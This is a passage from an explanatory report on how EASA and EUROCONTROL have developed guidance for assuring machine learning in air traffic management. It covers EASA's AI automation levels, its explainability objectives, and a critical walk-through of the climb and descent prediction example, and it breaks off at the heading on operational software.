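# EUROCONTROL's work with EASA on assuring machine learning in air traffic management

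## The two organisations and how they came to work together

Air traffic management (ATM) keeps aircraft apart and matches traffic to the capacity of airspace and airports. Much of this work depends on predicting things such as how fast a departing aircraft will climb, when a block of airspace will fill up, and how far apart two aircraft need to be as they line up to land. Machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to recorded data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, suits such problems, and European research projects were already trying it on several of them by 2018. Controllers act on these predictions, so someone has to show that a learned model is safe enough before it can feed a controller's screen. Aviation's established ways of showing this are designed for software that people write, instruction by instruction, to meet a written specification.

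The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the regulator, has been writing guidance on how it might approve machine learning for safety-related use. EUROCONTROL, which manages traffic flow across Europe, has contributed knowledge of air traffic management and two examples for testing the guidance.

### Who operates and who regulates

EUROCONTROL is an intergovernmental organisation of European states, and much of its work is operational. As Network Manager, it takes in the flight plans for the whole European network and balances demand against capacity, so that no group of controllers gets more aircraft than it can handle. EUROCONTROL's *The FLY AI Report* (2020) puts the network's 2019 traffic at 11.1 million flights and its en-route delays at 17.5 million minutes. EUROCONTROL also runs a control centre at Maastricht, whose controllers handle the upper airspace over the Benelux countries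 and north-west Germany. In the rest of Europe, controllers generally work for an air navigation service provider (ANSP), usually one per country.

EASA is the European Union's aviation safety regulator. It certifies aircraft, drafts regulations that the European Commission adopts, and publishes "acceptable means of compliance", which describe ways to meet a regulation. National authorities supervise most air navigation service providers, but EASA itself supervises the Network Manager, a role held by EUROCONTROL. EUROCONTROL has therefore been advising on guidance that its own supervisor may one day apply to it.

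ATM software on the ground turns radar returns into tracks, predicts each flight's path, warns of conflicts and helps controllers to space arrivals. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, a provider that wants to change its "functional system" has to show that the change is safe against criteria set for that particular change. EUROCONTROL explained in 2020 that ATM systems did not go through certification in the way that avionics do. The EU has since added a conformity assessment for some ATM equipment, but providers must still show that their own changes are safe, including the introduction of a learned model.

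### Why tracing requirements does not work for a learned model

For conventional software, the assurance argument depends on tracing requirements to code. Engineers start with what the system must do, derive requirements for the software and then for its parts, and then write the code. Every requirement should trace to code and a test, and every piece of code should trace back to a requirement, so that reviewers can find any function nobody asked for.

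In ATM, how much of this work a developer has to do usually depends on the software assurance level (SWAL), which runs from 1, the most demanding, to 4, the least. A safety assessment sets the level based on how severe the outcome of a software fault could be and how likely the fault is to lead to that outcome. A more demanding level requires more evidence and more independent checking. The SWAL is a measure of rigour in development, not a failure rate, and is not calculated from failure counts.

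Machine learning breaks the chain in the middle because a learned model's behaviour comes from its training data and learning process, a difficulty EASA identified in its first AI roadmap (2020). For example, a neural network might be required to estimate an aircraft's climb rate to within a certain error. Engineers can trace and test the code that runs the network, but that code only multiplies and adds, and it would be much the same for an unrelated task. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the numerical weights that training produced, and no single weight can be traced to a requirement. Assurance therefore has to focus on whether the data are correct, complete and similar to the traffic that the tool will meet.

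EASA also clarified that a network with fixed weights is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The concern is that people cannot easily predict the output for an input that was not in the training data, and that a very small change to an input may change the output. EASA proposed "learning assurance", a body of evidence about the data, the training and the trained model that takes the place of the missing links. The older methods would still apply above that layer, to the system as a whole, and below it, to the hardware and core software that run the model. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still said that the flow-down of requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour.

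The FLY AI report concluded that the existing ATM safety assessment framework "should remain fully appropriate". The two texts contradict each other less than they first appear to, because they mostly concern different things. A safety assessment covers the whole change, including controllers and procedures, while development assurance covers how the software inside it was built. Still, the two organisations' attitudes differed. EUROCONTROL already had a trajectory prediction tool in operation at Maastricht, and took it as evidence that careful use of the existing framework was enough for functions that are safety-relevant but not safety-critical. EASA, which had received its first applications for aircraft projects, was more inclined to see a gap.

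### Two documents in early 2020

EASA set up an internal task force on AI in October 2018 and published its Roadmap 1.0 in February 2020. It decided to write a single policy for all branches of aviation and planned to issue guidance in order of increasing automation: in 2021 for systems that assist a human, in 2022 for human-machine collaboration and in 2024 for more autonomous machines.

The roadmap covers ATM in about a page. Its examples come mostly from SESAR, the European research programme for modernising air traffic management, and include both of the subjects that EUROCONTROL later developed. EASA cited two projects, DART and COPTRA, that trained models on recorded trajectories to predict how aircraft perform. It also described time-based separation, a way of spacing landing aircraft that was already in use at Heathrow and that SESAR was refining with machine learning. EUROCONTROL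 was a founding member of the SESAR partnership, so its staff may well have contributed to some of this work, but the roadmap does not credit them. The acknowledgements mention only the Member States, and EUROCONTROL's name appears only in the disclaimer, as one of several sources of data on safety occurrences.

The FLY AI report followed on 5 March 2020. It grew out of EUROCONTROL's first conference on AI in aviation, in May 2019, after which EUROCONTROL, the European Commission and other partners set up the European Aviation Artificial Intelligence High Level Group. The report lists 26 participants, from airlines, airports, manufacturers, ANSPs, the controllers' federation, the military and the Commission. Five are EUROCONTROL staff and none is from EASA. In the preface, EUROCONTROL's director general, Eamonn Brennan, called the report a complement to EASA's roadmap. That is roughly right,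 because EASA wrote about trust and approval, while the group mostly wanted to speed up adoption.

On safety, though, the group asked for much of what EASA was about to attempt. It wanted guidelines specific to AI, safety cases adapted to AI-based tools, ways to reconcile approval with frequent model updates, and a way to narrow the gap in expertise between developers and regulators. It advised limiting quick deployment of AI to cybersecurity and operations that are not safety-critical until these existed.

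### Five proposals and two worked examples

The clearest evidence of the two bodies working together comes from three sets of slides from early 2021. One of them, *EASA AI Roadmap 1.0* (Soudain, 2020), is from a talk by EASA's AI project manager. It lists "coordination with EUROCONTROL" and active participation in the FLY AI group among the ways of carrying out the roadmap. (The title slide is dated 1 February 2020, evidently a slip for 2021.) So EASA had joined the group's work by then, though it is missing from the 2020 list of participants. The slides also give the first cases on which EASA meant to try out its draft guidance, one for each of several domains. The case for air operations was runway detection, from the Swiss company Daedalean, and the case for ATM was trajectory prediction, with EUROCONTROL's name beside it.

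The value of a single policy for all of aviation depends on how well it fits each branch. To test that fit, EASA needed a partner with a real tool, real traffic data and people who know how controllers work, and EUROCONTROL had all three.

The other two decks came from EUROCONTROL. Bosman (2021), in *Fly AI*, gave the Network Manager's candidate applications as climb and descent prediction, pre-tactical forecasting, time-based separation and the decoding of NOTAMs, the notices that warn pilots of hazards and closures. The same slides announced a series of FLY AI webinars, in which EASA was to lead the session on its coming guidance. A month later, on 1 March, Llobet Lopez (2021), in *Stepping stones towards a safe AI in aviation*, listed "ECTL-EASA Cooperation on AI" as a current activity (ECTL is EUROCONTROL) and named five use cases that EUROCONTROL had proposed:

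- pre-tactical forecasting, which estimates traffic in the days before a flight
- climb and descent
- detection of congestion in the network
- resolution of that congestion
- time-based separation

The list no longer included NOTAM decoding and now included the two congestion problems, so it was evidently still changing. Llobet Lopez spent most of the talk on time-based separation, including a diagram of which components would contain a learned model.

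EASA published its first concept paper in December 2021. Its two ATM examples were a tool for predicting climb and descent and a tool for time-based separation. These may have been chosen because both tools predict quantities that engineers can check against recorded flights, and both leave the decision to a controller. A tool for resolving congestion would have had to propose what to do, which would have made it a harder first example.

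The concept paper, EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, has 174 pages. The two examples from ATM, EUROCONTROL's field, fill 38 of them, which is about two thirds of the space for worked examples and far more than aircraft design gets. The sign-off page lists only EASA staff: an author, a reviewer who coordinated the agency's ATM expertise, and an approver. EASA warned that it had applied the guidelines to the examples only in part, and that the paper was not definitive guidance. It said the paper was meant to show applicants early what the agency might expect of them, and to provide a baseline for more automated systems.

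### From guidance towards rules

EUROCONTROL's part is less well documented after 2021. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0*, published in May 2023, has a fuller passage on ATM than its predecessor. It describes AI-enabled assistants as already in use, for example to improve trajectory prediction, and EASA expects "virtual co-controllers" to detect and resolve conflicts by about 2035. The roadmap has no acknowledgements and does not name EUROCONTROL, though its action plan includes a line under which EASA would take part in initiatives such as the "FLY AI group". The record shows that EUROCONTROL proposed the use cases and that EASA took up two of them, but not who wrote which pages or how the two sides settled disagreements.

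Roadmap 2.0 also set out how guidance would become law. EASA planned general AI rules for all of aviation, followed by an analysis of what else each domain would need.

Issue 2 of the concept paper, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, came out on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. Issue 2 runs to 283 pages and extends the guidance to "human-AI teaming", in which a system takes some decisions automatically under human oversight. It keeps the two ATM examples, which are slightly longer at 42 pages. It remained non-binding, for use until there were rules. EASA announced that a rulemaking task, RMT.0742, would turn the paper's content into generic rules and means of compliance.

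In April 2024, a month after Issue 2, EASA and EUROCONTROL signed a Memorandum of Cooperation. Their AI work was at least three years old by then. EASA's 2026 page about the cooperation lists nine annexes, five pilot projects and six joint activities for the year, none of which has AI assurance in its name. The annexes range from data sharing and training to cybersecurity and civil-military matters. The pilot projects include rules for ATM equipment and services for drone traffic, and the year's activities are mostly about drones and interference with satellite navigation. The annex on innovation and research or the pilot project on equipment rules could cover the AI work, so the list is only weak evidence that the work has stopped. It does suggest that neither organisation now treats AI assurance as a main part of their cooperation.

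On 10 November 2025 EASA began consulting on draft rules by publishing a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07. According to EASA, the draft contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness and responds to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the task is meant to meet the Act's requirements and to make deployment possible in particular aviation domains. The comment period closed in March 2026. The more important text for an ANSP is still to come, because the general specifications have to connect with the ATM rules it already follows. AINonline's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, for the individual domains, would follow in 2026. EASA's list of recent AI deliverables for the September 2026 conference included the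 first proposal but not the second.

Issue 3 of the concept paper is also a draft. EASA released it on 3 June 2026 as "Proposed Issue 03" and took comments until 12 August. It adds advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA (2026) called it the last concept paper that Roadmap 2.0 foresees. Each stage has taken longer than the one before:

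| Guidance for | Date planned in 2020 | Date planned in 2023 | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance to a human (Level 1) | 2021 | already out | Issue 1, December 2021 |
| Human-AI teaming (Level 2) | 2022 | 2023 | Draft in February 2023; Issue 2, March 2024 |
| Advanced automation (Level 3) | 2024 | 2025 | Draft of Issue 3, June 2026 |

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, has started with individual applications and intends to draw general guidance from them. EASA wrote its guidance first, which gives applicants something to aim for early, but the guidance is based on less experience.

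Industry has also been writing its own standard, through a joint group of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and SAE, its American counterpart. Both EASA and EUROCONTROL have taken part. EUROCAE numbers the document ED-324. Llobet Lopez listed it under SAE's number, AS6983, as a process standard for developing and approving safety-related aviation products that use AI. EASA intends to draw partly on the group's results to complete its means of compliance. In Issue 2, EASA described the standard as still in preparation.

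FLY AI has also continued. It held an event in November 2026, and a revised version of the 2020 report is due early in 2027.

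## How EASA grades AI by the controller's role, and what must be explained

EASA sorts AI tools into levels by the role the controller still has. One tool might only improve a number on the controller's screen, while another might send instructions to aircraft on its own. The AI level mainly determines what evidence is needed about the people who use the tool, including what the tool must explain to them. It does not measure danger, and it is separate from the software assurance level, which mainly determines what evidence is needed about the model.

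### The levels

In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA bases the levels on a scheme that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. The scheme divides the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. EASA also considers how much authority the person keeps, where authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

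| Level | Who decides and acts | What the person can oversee and override | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The person decides, using information that the tool gathers or analyses | Everything | Software that checks a climb instruction for conflicts, with better analysis of the climb |
| 1B, assistance | The person decides, and the tool helps with the choice | Everything | A better landing sequence from an arrival management tool |
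| 2A, cooperation | The tool acts automatically, under the person's direction | Every decision and every action | Detecting and resolving conflicts between aircraft |
| 2B, collaboration | Both decide and act | Every action, but not a check on every decision | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | The tool decides and acts | Selected decisions and actions, after an alert | One operator supervising several drones |
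| 3B, non-supervised automation | The tool decides and acts | Nothing, because no user is involved | Control of a block of airspace without a controller |

A 1A tool can organise, combine or predict information, while a 1B tool helps the person choose a course of action. The choice may be between only two options, such as accepting or changing a suggested radio frequency.

An applicant has to classify the system by the main tasks a person does with it. EASA warns against splitting it into small functions, because some of these are not meant to be supervised and could raise the level unnecessarily. The classification covers only the system with a learned model. If its parts fall at different levels, the whole system takes the highest, and in case of doubt the applicant should assume the higher level. A tool that also has a less automatic mode keeps the level of its most capable mode, whichever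 one the controller is using.

The line between Levels 1 and 2 is less clear than the table suggests. EASA states in its overview that the person carries out all actions at Level 1, but in a note to the detailed rules it allows automatic action at that level and treats it as irrelevant to the classification. The same rules assign Level 2A to a tool that automatically carries out a person's decision. If a controller approves a new altitude and the software transmits it to the aircraft, the note seems to permit Level 1 but the 2A rule does not. The applicant would then have to follow the instruction to assume the higher level.

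The draft of Issue 3 adds a Level 0. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA describes this level as automated gathering and analysis of information, with no direct interaction with a user and no link to decision-making. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of the draft's opening chapters, distinguishes Level 0 from Level 1 only by whether there is direct contact with a user. The difference between the two descriptions could matter for models deep inside an ATM system. The model in EUROCONTROL's climb and descent example feeds its estimates into a trajectory prediction, and a controller may never see the estimates themselves. But people use the trajectory to make decisions, so under EASA's wording the model probably stays at Level 1.

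The name of Level 2 is changing too. Issue 2 uses "human-AI teaming" for all of Level 2. EASA (2026) uses "human-AI cooperation and collaboration" in its announcement of the new draft, and according to the blog summary, the draft reserves "teaming" for Level 2B.

Level 3 is mostly new, and it has to fit with the EU AI Act. In the 2024 talk *The AI Act and its impact on the aviation sector*, André, an official of the European Commission's AI Office, listed human oversight among the requirements for high-risk systems. A 3B system that nobody is watching seems unlikely to comply. EASA was evidently unsure as well, because Soudain's slides from the same year, *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, showed a possible further level for autonomous AI with a question mark beside it. This level was future work, if the Act's article on oversight allowed it.

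The blog summary describes two kinds of oversight in the draft. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate system emulates the person who would otherwise be watching. The Act refers to oversight by "natural persons", so delegated oversight will probably be harder to defend.

### Classifying the approach spacing tool

EUROCONTROL's spacing tool puts two marks on the approach controller's screen. The final target distance (FTD) shows the minimum separation at the runway threshold, and the initial target distance (ITD) shows the spacing to set up earlier in the approach.

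The FTD part is Level 1A, because it changes little in the controller's task. The ITD part is 1B, because it is a new aid the controller has to rely on. The tool as a whole therefore takes the higher level, 1B.

The ITD result does not follow easily from the rule about choosing between options, because an ITD is a prediction and EASA's boundary rules place predictions at 1A. The reasoning fits better with a separate table on human factors, in which EASA assigns 1A to tools that leave the user's current way of working unchanged and 1B to tools that change it. Issue 2 therefore tests the same boundary by both the kind of output and the effect on the job, and the two tests can give different results. The difference matters little here, since an applicant in doubt would have to choose 1B anyway.

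### Why EUROCONTROL's taxonomy gives a different answer

In 2021 EUROCONTROL profiled the FTD function in its own automation taxonomy as A5-B5-C4-D1. The letters stand for the same four functions, from acquiring information (A) to acting (D), and a higher number means more automation. D1 is near the bottom of its scale, as expected, because the controller still does the spacing. C4 means low-level automatic decision-making, which is surprising because EASA's Level 1A involves no automatic decisions.

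The likely explanation is that the two schemes are about different decisions. EUROCONTROL's taxonomy rates each function inside the tool. The software selects one separation value without offering the controller alternatives, which amounts to a small automatic decision. EASA starts from the controller's whole task, which is to deliver safely spaced aircraft to the runway. For that task the value is just information, and the controller still decides which speeds and headings to assign. EASA's warning against splitting a system into small functions is more or less a warning against using a profile like EUROCONTROL's to set the AI level.

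Both descriptions are reasonable, but the profile makes it clearer than "1A" does that the controller will usually accept the software's value in practice. A time-based minimum corresponds to a different distance when the wind changes, so the controller cannot simply compare the mark with a fixed figure learned in training. EASA could reply that the software assurance level exists to deal with the consequences of a wrong value. That is fair as regards the software, but the controller still needs some kind of explanation to recognise when to doubt a mark.

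### Explanations for engineers and investigators

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, on how an AI application produces its results. It distinguishes two types by audience. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, approval authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who want a detailed view of the model and usually have time to study it. Operational explainability is for the person using the tool, who may have only a few seconds to understand an explanation.

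Engineers and investigators need explanations at every AI level, and the amount depends mainly on how critical the system is. Under objectives EXP-01 to EXP-03, the applicant must list these people, work out what each needs and choose methods to provide it. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help find remaining bias, and support the case that the model has no unintended behaviour.

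An explanation can cover the whole model or a single output. An engineer working on the spacing tool might want to know how strongly its predictions generally depend on wind, while an investigator would want to know why one mark appeared where it did on a particular morning.

It is less clear how to produce such explanations. Most of the methods EASA names come from image recognition. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the result. These methods are of little use for a spacing tool, which doesn't work from images. EASA describes them as illustrative and expects research to produce better ones.

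The remaining development objectives are more concrete. The system should:

- indicate how confident it is in its output (EXP-04)
- check that its inputs stay within the operational design domain, both in their range and in their distribution (EXP-05)
- check that its outputs and its confidence stay within set limits (EXP-06 and EXP-07)
- supply the results of these checks for recording (EXP-08)

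EXP-09 requires enough recorded data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA intends the data for three uses. The organisation operating the tool needs them for its own safety management. The applicant needs them to spot drift, where live traffic gradually stops resembling the traffic the model was designed for. Investigators need them to reconstruct an incident, including how the person and the system interacted, which may require voice recordings or images of the workstation. For the spacing tool, an investigator would need the marks, the inputs behind them and a record of what the controller did next.

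### What a controller should be able to find out

Operational explainability starts at Level 1B. For 1A tools, EASA considers the existing requirements for interface design sufficient. That is plausible for a cockpit, where certification specifications already cover how equipment should support the crew and help them manage errors. ATM has no equivalent specifications. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 requires a provider to consider the human side of a change when it assesses safety, but does not require human factors work in the design of equipment. EASA instead refers ATM applicants to existing material, including a SESAR process for assessing human performance and EUROCONTROL's "human factors case". EUROCONTROL's earlier work therefore fills a gap in the rules, but only as non-binding advice.

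Neither of EUROCONTROL's examples in Issue 2 works through the explainability objectives. For a controller looking at an ITD mark, the operational ones might amount to something like this:

- For each output, the applicant works out what explanation the controller needs (EXP-10). The answer could differ between the FTD and the ITD, even though the tool has a single level.
- The explanation is clear, and the controller can use it to judge whether the output is appropriate (EXP-11 and EXP-12). The wind that the tool assumed might be enough for this. A list of the model's internal weights would not.
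- The amount of detail suits the task, the situation and the controller's experience (EXP-13), and controllers can adjust it if the tool has that option (EXP-14). During a busy arrival period, a single symbol might be all that anyone can absorb.
- The explanation comes at a useful time, with more available on request (EXP-15 and EXP-16). A warning about an ITD is of little use after the controller has already set up the spacing.
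- The explanation is valid (EXP-17). EASA suggests no way of demonstrating this, which is a real gap, because an explanation method can produce a plausible story that does not match what the model computed.
- Training and procedures cover what to do when the monitoring finds unusual inputs or low confidence (EXP-18), and the controller learns about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct for them (EXP-19).

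EASA accepts that more explanation is not always better. A long explanation takes effort to read, and a very short one may not help the controller understand. Part of EASA's solution is "latent explainability", in which people learn in training how a system works and later use that knowledge to interpret what it does. This suits approach control, where controllers rarely have time to read a justification for each mark. The moment-to-moment display could then be used mainly to explain exceptions.

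For a spacing tool, EXP-18 and EXP-19 probably matter most, because the tool's mark looks equally precise whether the model was trained on thousands of similar approaches or hardly any. EASA describes explanation as one of several contributors to trust, and points out that warning users of a malfunction will not increase their trust in the system. That seems right, and a good explanation should sometimes lead a controller to trust a mark less.

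### Cooperation and collaboration

At Level 2, the system does some of the work itself. In cooperation (2A), it helps the person achieve their own goal. Tasks are divided in advance, and the system reports what it has decided or done. In collaboration (2B), the person and the system share a goal, exchange information about the situation and redistribute tasks as they go. Communication is essential in collaboration but much less important in cooperation.

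EASA's "allocation scheme" is the full set of tasks that either the controller or the AI could take on, and its "allocation pattern" is who has which tasks at a given moment. The scheme is fixed at both 2A and 2B. The pattern is predefined at 2A and can change during operations at 2B. A task can pass between the controller and the AI, but they cannot both hold it at once.

Suppose software resolves conflicts between aircraft in level cruise while the controller handles all climbing and descending aircraft. This would be cooperation if the designers set the split in advance, and collaboration if the controller and the software could renegotiate it as traffic built up. Collaboration would require each to have up-to-date information on what the other was handling. At either level, the controller must be able to intervene. At level 2A, that includes cross-checking every decision, which may limit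 how much work the tool can save.

EASA has had little to test its teaming guidance on. It found no compelling Level 2 example outside research, so for Issue 2 it used an invented one, a virtual co-pilot called Proxima. Both ATM examples are Level 1. The guidance has therefore been tested mainly on an imaginary system in a cockpit. A control room is different because a controller handles many aircraft at once and works with pilots and neighbouring controllers.

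Conflict detection and resolution is the obvious ATM candidate for Level 2, and EASA gives it as an example of 2A. In 2024 it was the only ATM application on Soudain's list of use cases. Waller's later version adds flow management. Neither list gives an AI level or results from trials with controllers, so they show where EASA expects Level 2 in ATM, but not whether controllers can work safely with it.

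### Objections to the levels

One objection is to the idea of teaming itself. At EASA's AI conference in July 2024, Trung Pham of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) presented "Do NOT Personify AI" as one of the agency's guiding principles. The FAA views AI as a tool, not an intelligent being. EASA had already conceded part of this in Issue 2, where it explains that an AI system has a "situation representation" rather than situation awareness, and that EASA uses the term "shared situation awareness" only for ease of reading. Using "teaming" for 2B alone would move EASA further away from personifying AI.

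The disagreement is partly about words, but responsibility is a more serious problem. EASA holds that the user remains accountable for operations throughout Level 2, yet at 2B the user has only partial authority because the system takes some decisions without approval. A controller could be held accountable for a software decision they had no realistic chance to check. EASA's safeguard is that the user can intervene in every action, but this works only if the user notices the problem in time.

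EASA has partly recognised this in more recent statements. In the September 2026 paper, it wrote that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little. It suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. This is a better question than whether an override exists, but a developer can only answer it by having controllers use the tool.

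Another objection is that industries grade automation in incompatible ways. EASA's Scientific Committee, a group of outside experts who advise its executive director, compared schemes for aircraft, drones, cars, railways and medicine. Its chairman, Peter Hecker, told the 2024 conference that the existing schemes do not match easily and that their boundaries are not always clear or consistent. But the committee concluded that EASA's levels have clear boundaries and map coherently onto the scheme of any domain. That seems too generous, given the example of the spacing tool. An engineer converting EUROCONTROL's C4 into an EASA level would probably look first at Level 2, but the FTD function is Level 1A.

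## Learning assurance, worked through on climb and descent prediction

EASA relies on learning assurance for evidence about the model itself. According to Aviation Today (2021), EASA's 2021 draft guidance identified the main challenge as showing that a model trained on a sample of past data will also work on new data. Engineers call this ability generalisation. They also want the model to be robust, meaning that its output stays acceptable when an input is unusual or slightly wrong.

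Engineers often draw the conventional route from requirements down to code and back up through tests as a V. EASA and Daedalean stretched the V into a W for machine learning, and their diagram appears in EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021). The W has two low points because engineers build two things, a trained model and then the operational software that runs it, and have to check both. The steps are roughly these:

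1. Set requirements for the model, including its operational design domain (ODD).
2. Collect and prepare the data.
3. Choose a type of model and train it.
4. Check the trained model on data kept back from training.
5. Turn the trained model into operational software.
6. Check the result, which EASA calls the inference model.
7. Review the data and the learning independently, and verify the original requirements.

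EUROCONTROL's climb and descent example goes through most of these steps. The version EASA printed in Issue 2 still follows the objectives of Issue 1, so it does not test the revised ones.

### The calculation that the network would replace

The Network Manager predicts a 4D trajectory, a path in three dimensions and time, for each flight. It makes the first prediction when the flight plan arrives and updates it whenever the plan, the expected taxi time or the aircraft's reported position changes. Airline dispatchers, controllers and flow managers use the predictions. EASA estimates that the Network Manager computes roughly 300 million trajectories on a normal day with 30,000 flights, partly because flow managers run many simulations.

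The existing software relies on BADA, EUROCONTROL's database of aircraft performance, for climb and descent. A real aircraft may climb more slowly than predicted because it is heavy, the weather differs from the forecast or a controller has told it to level off. The Network Manager usually doesn't know the take-off weight in advance. Airlines keep it confidential because it could reveal how they run their flights, according to *Prediction of Aircraft Take-off Weight using Machine Learning* (Gheorghe, 2024), a master's thesis written at EUROCONTROL.

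EUROCONTROL hoped that a neural network could learn from past flights what the database leaves out. The network would supply only the climb and descent rates, and an existing software package called Curtain would still build the trajectory from them.

### Requirements and the safety case

EUROCONTROL's safety expert set out the requirements in a "safety support case", *Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021). The Network Manager does not control aircraft, so it has to show that its services still work as specified, and the organisations that use them assess the effect on air traffic control.

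The team listed the ways the new software could fail and traced the effects. An error in a few trajectories could give controllers wrong flight plan data, distort the expected demand for airspace or lead to a wrong transponder code. A failure affecting most trajectories could stop flight planning or flow management altogether.

Krastev derived 18 requirements from this analysis and from a study of normal operation. The most important ones are about containing errors:

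- Curtain must have another way to calculate the rates, such as the BADA tables.
- Curtain must check each prediction against set criteria, and the AI module must return an error code if it detects a wrong prediction itself.
- The system must time each prediction and raise an alarm if it takes too long.
- The software must meet SWAL 4, the least demanding level, as the systems around it do.

The accuracy requirement is much weaker. The network must "in general" make trajectories more accurate than BADA does. Krastev explains that nobody could credibly estimate the improvement before an operational trial, because controllers' instructions, take-off weights and weather all affect the result. That is a fair point, but without a figure, the later tests have no pass mark. A network that was slightly more accurate overall but much less accurate for one type of aircraft could still meet the requirement.

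The ODD also lacks detail. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, describes it as a key part of the developer's argument because it guides how the developer selects and prepares data. EUROCONTROL's published example specifies the European Civil Aviation Conference area but does not list permitted aircraft types, airports or input ranges. This may be partly because, as Werner points out, EASA sets objectives for developers without any regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them.

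One assumption in the safety case looks doubtful. Krastev assumes that successive wrong predictions for different flights cannot occur "by design", because testing would find any such problem and the team would then improve the model. But a learned model's errors often come in groups. If the network is wrong about a new aircraft type, it will probably be wrong about every flight by that type. Testing might reveal this, but the design does not prevent it.

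The safety case's approval page also shows how closely the two organisations worked. François Triboulet signed it as EASA's coordinator for ATM expertise, apparently on secondment from EUROCONTROL, and EASA lists Triboulet as the reviewer of Issue 1. EASA therefore had someone with inside knowledge of the example, but this made the example a less independent test of the guidance.

### Preparing the data

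EUROCONTROL took data from its own archive on nearly all flights in the Network Manager's area between 1 January 2018 and 30 September 2020, and added weather forecasts from the UK Met Office. To give the network examples of right answers, the team divided each recorded climb and descent into altitude bands, estimated when the aircraft crossed the edges of each band, and calculated its vertical rate between those times.

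These rates were noisy, so the team smoothed them with a moving average over five values. The radar positions used to calculate them arrive only about every 30 seconds. Gheorghe suggests this may be too slow for climbs and descents, and reports a recommendation to retrain the network on the positions that aircraft broadcast, which are available about every five seconds.

The team then removed the cruise phase and "yo-yo" flights, which climb and descend several times. EASA presents removing the yo-yo flights as a way to make the data more accurate. It probably makes training easier, but the Network Manager still has to predict these flights' trajectories. They should either be in the data or be outside the ODD and handled by the older method.

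EUROCONTROL also reports discarding climb rates above 1,000 feet per minute as physically unrealistic, but airliners often climb at two or three times that rate. The limit is probably a misprint, because the team removed only about 0.1% of 400 million samples and a real limit of 1,000 would have removed far more. Readers therefore cannot tell what limit the team used in this worked example of data quality.

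The team started with about 40 candidate inputs and ranked them by "permutation importance". This method shuffles the values of one input at a time and measures how much worse the predictions become. The final list for the climb model has ten inputs:

- the altitude band
- the climb rate in the existing planned trajectory
- the aircraft type, the individual aircraft's registration and the airline
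- the latitude and longitude of the departure airport, and of the destination
- the day of the year

Several of these probably stand in for the missing take-off weight. A distant destination, for example, means more fuel on board. No weather input made the final list, although the team had put considerable work into the forecasts. Wind and temperature come near the bottom of the fuller ranking that Gheorghe reproduces.

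The planned climb rate was the second most important input, and it comes from the method the network is meant to replace. Either the old calculation would have to keep running to supply it, or the network would have to use an input unlike the one it was trained on. EUROCONTROL does not say which it intended. If the old calculation keeps running, an error in it could affect both the network and the fallback.

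EASA expects an applicant to show that the data are complete and representative. EUROCONTROL argued that they were complete because the archive covered three years (in fact 33 months) and thousands of people used it daily. It argued that they were representative because the archive covered the whole region. These facts show that the archive is large and well maintained, but not that there were enough samples for each aircraft type and airport, or that the mix resembled future traffic, especially since the last months fell in the pandemic. EASA has since managed MLEAP, a research project to find practical methods for demonstrating representativeness, generalisation and robustness.

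The security assessment was also narrow, covering only the development phase and leaving the transfer of the model into operations out of scope. The team considered the risk of someone tampering with the training data to be under control because the system was isolated and all the data came from a controlled source.

### Training the network

The network has six hidden layers, with 512, 512, 256, 256, 128 and 64 neurons. It has ten inputs, one output and roughly half a million adjustable weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce a "loss", a measure of how wrong the predictions are.

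EASA gives the loss function as mean absolute error. For each sample, this takes the difference between the predicted and actual rates, ignores the sign, and then averages over all samples:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |predicted rate − actual rate|

Gheorghe, who worked from a draft of EUROCONTROL's internal report, names root mean squared error instead. This is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. EASA's version is probably right, because its training curve also shows mean absolute error. The choice matters for safety because training on mean absolute error penalizes an occasional very bad prediction less heavily.

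The choice of loss function is also a problem because, according to EASA, the team picked the one that seemed to give the best results on the test set. Developers should make such choices on a separate validation set, and keeping the two sets apart is one of EASA's own objectives. With so many samples, choosing among a few loss functions would probably not distort the results much, and "test set" may just be loose wording.

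### Checking the trained model

EUROCONTROL set aside a random 5% of about 370 million samples as the test set and used 20% of the remainder for validation. EASA's text gives the size of the test set as 25 million samples, but 5% of 370 million is 18.5 million. EUROCONTROL justified the split by arguing that a test set this large makes random error very small, which is true for either number.

A large test set does not help if its samples are too similar to those used for training. Even at the 2019 rate of about 11 million flights a year, 370 million samples over 33 months is an average of about 12 per flight. If the team split the data by sample, most flights in the test set would also have samples in the training set, from other altitude bands on the same climb. The inputs include the registration, the airports and the day of the year, which together nearly identify a single flight, so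 the network could do well on the test partly by memorizing how that flight climbed. Splitting by whole flights, or by date, would have prevented this. EUROCONTROL may have done so, but EASA says only that the choice was random.

The results of this test appear mainly as plots of predicted against actual climb rates. EASA reports that the network's predictions scatter much less than BADA's. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the network generalises, given the doubt about the split.

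### From trained model to operational software

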